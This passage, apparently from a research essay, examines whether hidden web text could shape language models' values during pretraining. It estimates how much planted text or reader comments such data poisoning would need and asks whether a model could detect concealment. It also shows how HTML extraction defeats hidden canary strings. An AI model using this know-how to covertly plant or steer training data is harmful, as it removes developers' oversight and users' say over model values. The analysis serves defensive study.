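Tice and colleagues used 5.5 billion tokens, and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a study of how the amount of text matters, starts at 1 million. The 15,387 instructions in the whole census would total less than 800,000 tokens, even at 50 tokens each. By the rough estimate in the previous section, perhaps 130 of the pages would reach a corpus with their instructions intact, which leaves about 6,500 tokens.

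Planting enough text in reader comments would be just as hard. At 50 tokens per comment, 5.5 billion tokens would take 110 million surviving comments. If 0.13% of attempts succeed, as Graf and colleagues estimated, someone would have to try posting on about 85 billion pages, 40 times as many as Common Crawl collected in August 2026. Matching the 500 million tokens that Tice and colleagues added late would still take nearly 8 billion attempts.

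Hidden text about AI would have to compete with everything else written on the subject, unlike a backdoor's trigger, which clean text doesn't counteract. Tice and colleagues' filter flagged 9.3% of their pretraining text as about AI or hostile non-human minds. The filter was deliberately broad, so the true share is lower, but even a tenth of the flagged text would be more than 4 billion tokens.

Copying the same few passages wouldn't do much to help someone shape a model's values with hidden text, because deduplication removes repeated text. The documents in the experiments came in many forms and covered thousands of situations. Someone could use a language model to write similarly varied documents and hide them, but would then have to get millions of pages through the filters.

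Other kinds of hidden text are plentiful, such as authors' comments in scientific papers and programmers' notes in code. These could influence a model's habits, for example how it talks about unfinished work. But few of them describe how an AI should behave, and no experiment seems to have measured their effect on a model's values.

### Can a model tell that text was hidden?

Suppose someone adds a sentence in white letters to the article on the Ostrell Bridge: "A good AI admits when sources disagree." After extraction, the passage reads:

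> It opened in 1932. A good AI admits when sources disagree.

The tokens are the same as if the sentence had been visible, so the model can't learn from this passage that anyone concealed it.

A model could still learn to guess which text was hidden. A sentence about AI is out of place in an article about a bridge, and the model may have read other pages that explain how people hide instructions. Over many examples, it could associate abrupt remarks to AI systems with concealment. But visible advertisements and badly extracted menus also interrupt articles, so an interruption is not a reliable sign of hidden text. In a code corpus, the comment marks usually remain, and a model can learn directly that the text between them is a note.

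The special token in Minder and colleagues' experiment similarly marked where the reflections began. Their published variations changed the content, position and number of the reflections but kept the marker, so they don't show what would happen if an extractor removed it. In one variation, reflections in the third person did little better than ordinary pretraining on a test of the written principles, which suggests that the voice matters. The sentence on the bridge page is also in the third person, and without a marker a model would be unlikely to treat it as a statement of its own values.

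### Notices to dataset builders

Some documents include a request that people building training sets leave them out. The best-known form is the canary string, a unique sequence of characters that builders can search for. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, introduced one in 2022 to keep its questions out of training data. Other benchmarks adopted the idea, often including the BIG-bench string in their own so that one search would find both.

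The strings have not reliably worked. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, an online post, lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as models that can reproduce the BIG-bench string. These models must have trained on text containing the string, but not necessarily on the test questions, because people also quote the string when they discuss it.

According to the post, Google chooses not to filter on canary strings and uses other methods to remove benchmarks. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini defends this choice, saying that Google's filter searches for the test questions themselves, so it should also catch copies without a canary. The post's author objects that this misses benchmarks Google hasn't thought of. The commenter agrees that using both methods would cover more cases.

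Hiding a canary string can defeat its purpose. If a site puts the string in an HTML comment, Resiliparse and jusText delete it before any filter runs on the extracted text, so the article enters the corpus without the string that marked it for removal. A visible string at the end of the article would be safer. To respect hidden strings, a corpus builder would have to search the original HTML.

Metadata has a different weakness, which is that a crawler's operator can ignore it. A site can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid, or send a similar request in the headers of a single page, and crawler software can read both automatically if the operator chooses to comply. The data-protection notices in the census depend even more on the builder, because a sentence objecting to reuse has no effect unless someone has written a program to look for it. If the sentence survives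 extraction, it may become more training text.

People could also abuse a reliable system. If every builder discarded pages with a known canary, someone could remove an article from future training data by posting the string in its reader comments. Builders would need to check that the canary came from the site's owner.

### A supplement to post-training, or an open channel?

Tice and colleagues recommend that developers add documents about well-behaved AI to their training data. This is reasonable because post-training covers a limited range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues think that outside this range, Claude 4 fell back on what it had learned about AI from pretraining, including science fiction. Documents can change what a model expects of AI and explain the reasons behind a rule. They are also easy to add, since a developer can use them on an existing base model. In Tice and colleagues'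 tests, adding them lowered average performance on general benchmarks by only 2 to 4 points.

The opposing worry is that a method for giving a model good values also works for other values. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider the harmful effect modest compared with the benefit. That is true of the misaligned documents they added throughout training, but less true of those they added late, which raised the score from 45% to 73.5% before post-training. The cheese experiment raises a related problem. Both models received identical fine-tuning examples, so someone who inspected only those examples couldn't have predicted which values each model would learn.

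Brazilek and Tidmarsh openly published their work on compassion for animals, and many people would welcome the result. But if an outside group could instil that value through the web without the developer's knowledge, a government or a company with something to sell could instil its own values the same way. The developer would have no record of which values came from whom, and users would have no say in them.

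Both sides can accept a distinction between documents that a developer selects and text that outsiders slip in. A developer can write its own documents, publish them for criticism and test models with and without them, while removing hidden text from crawled pages. Little would be lost, because people who want to influence future models can write openly, and visible text is more likely to survive cleaning. It would be harder to deal with someone who publishes millions of visible, varied and well-written pages about how AI behaves. Removing hidden text would not affect those pages, which would be much closer than hidden text to the documents that worked in the experiments.
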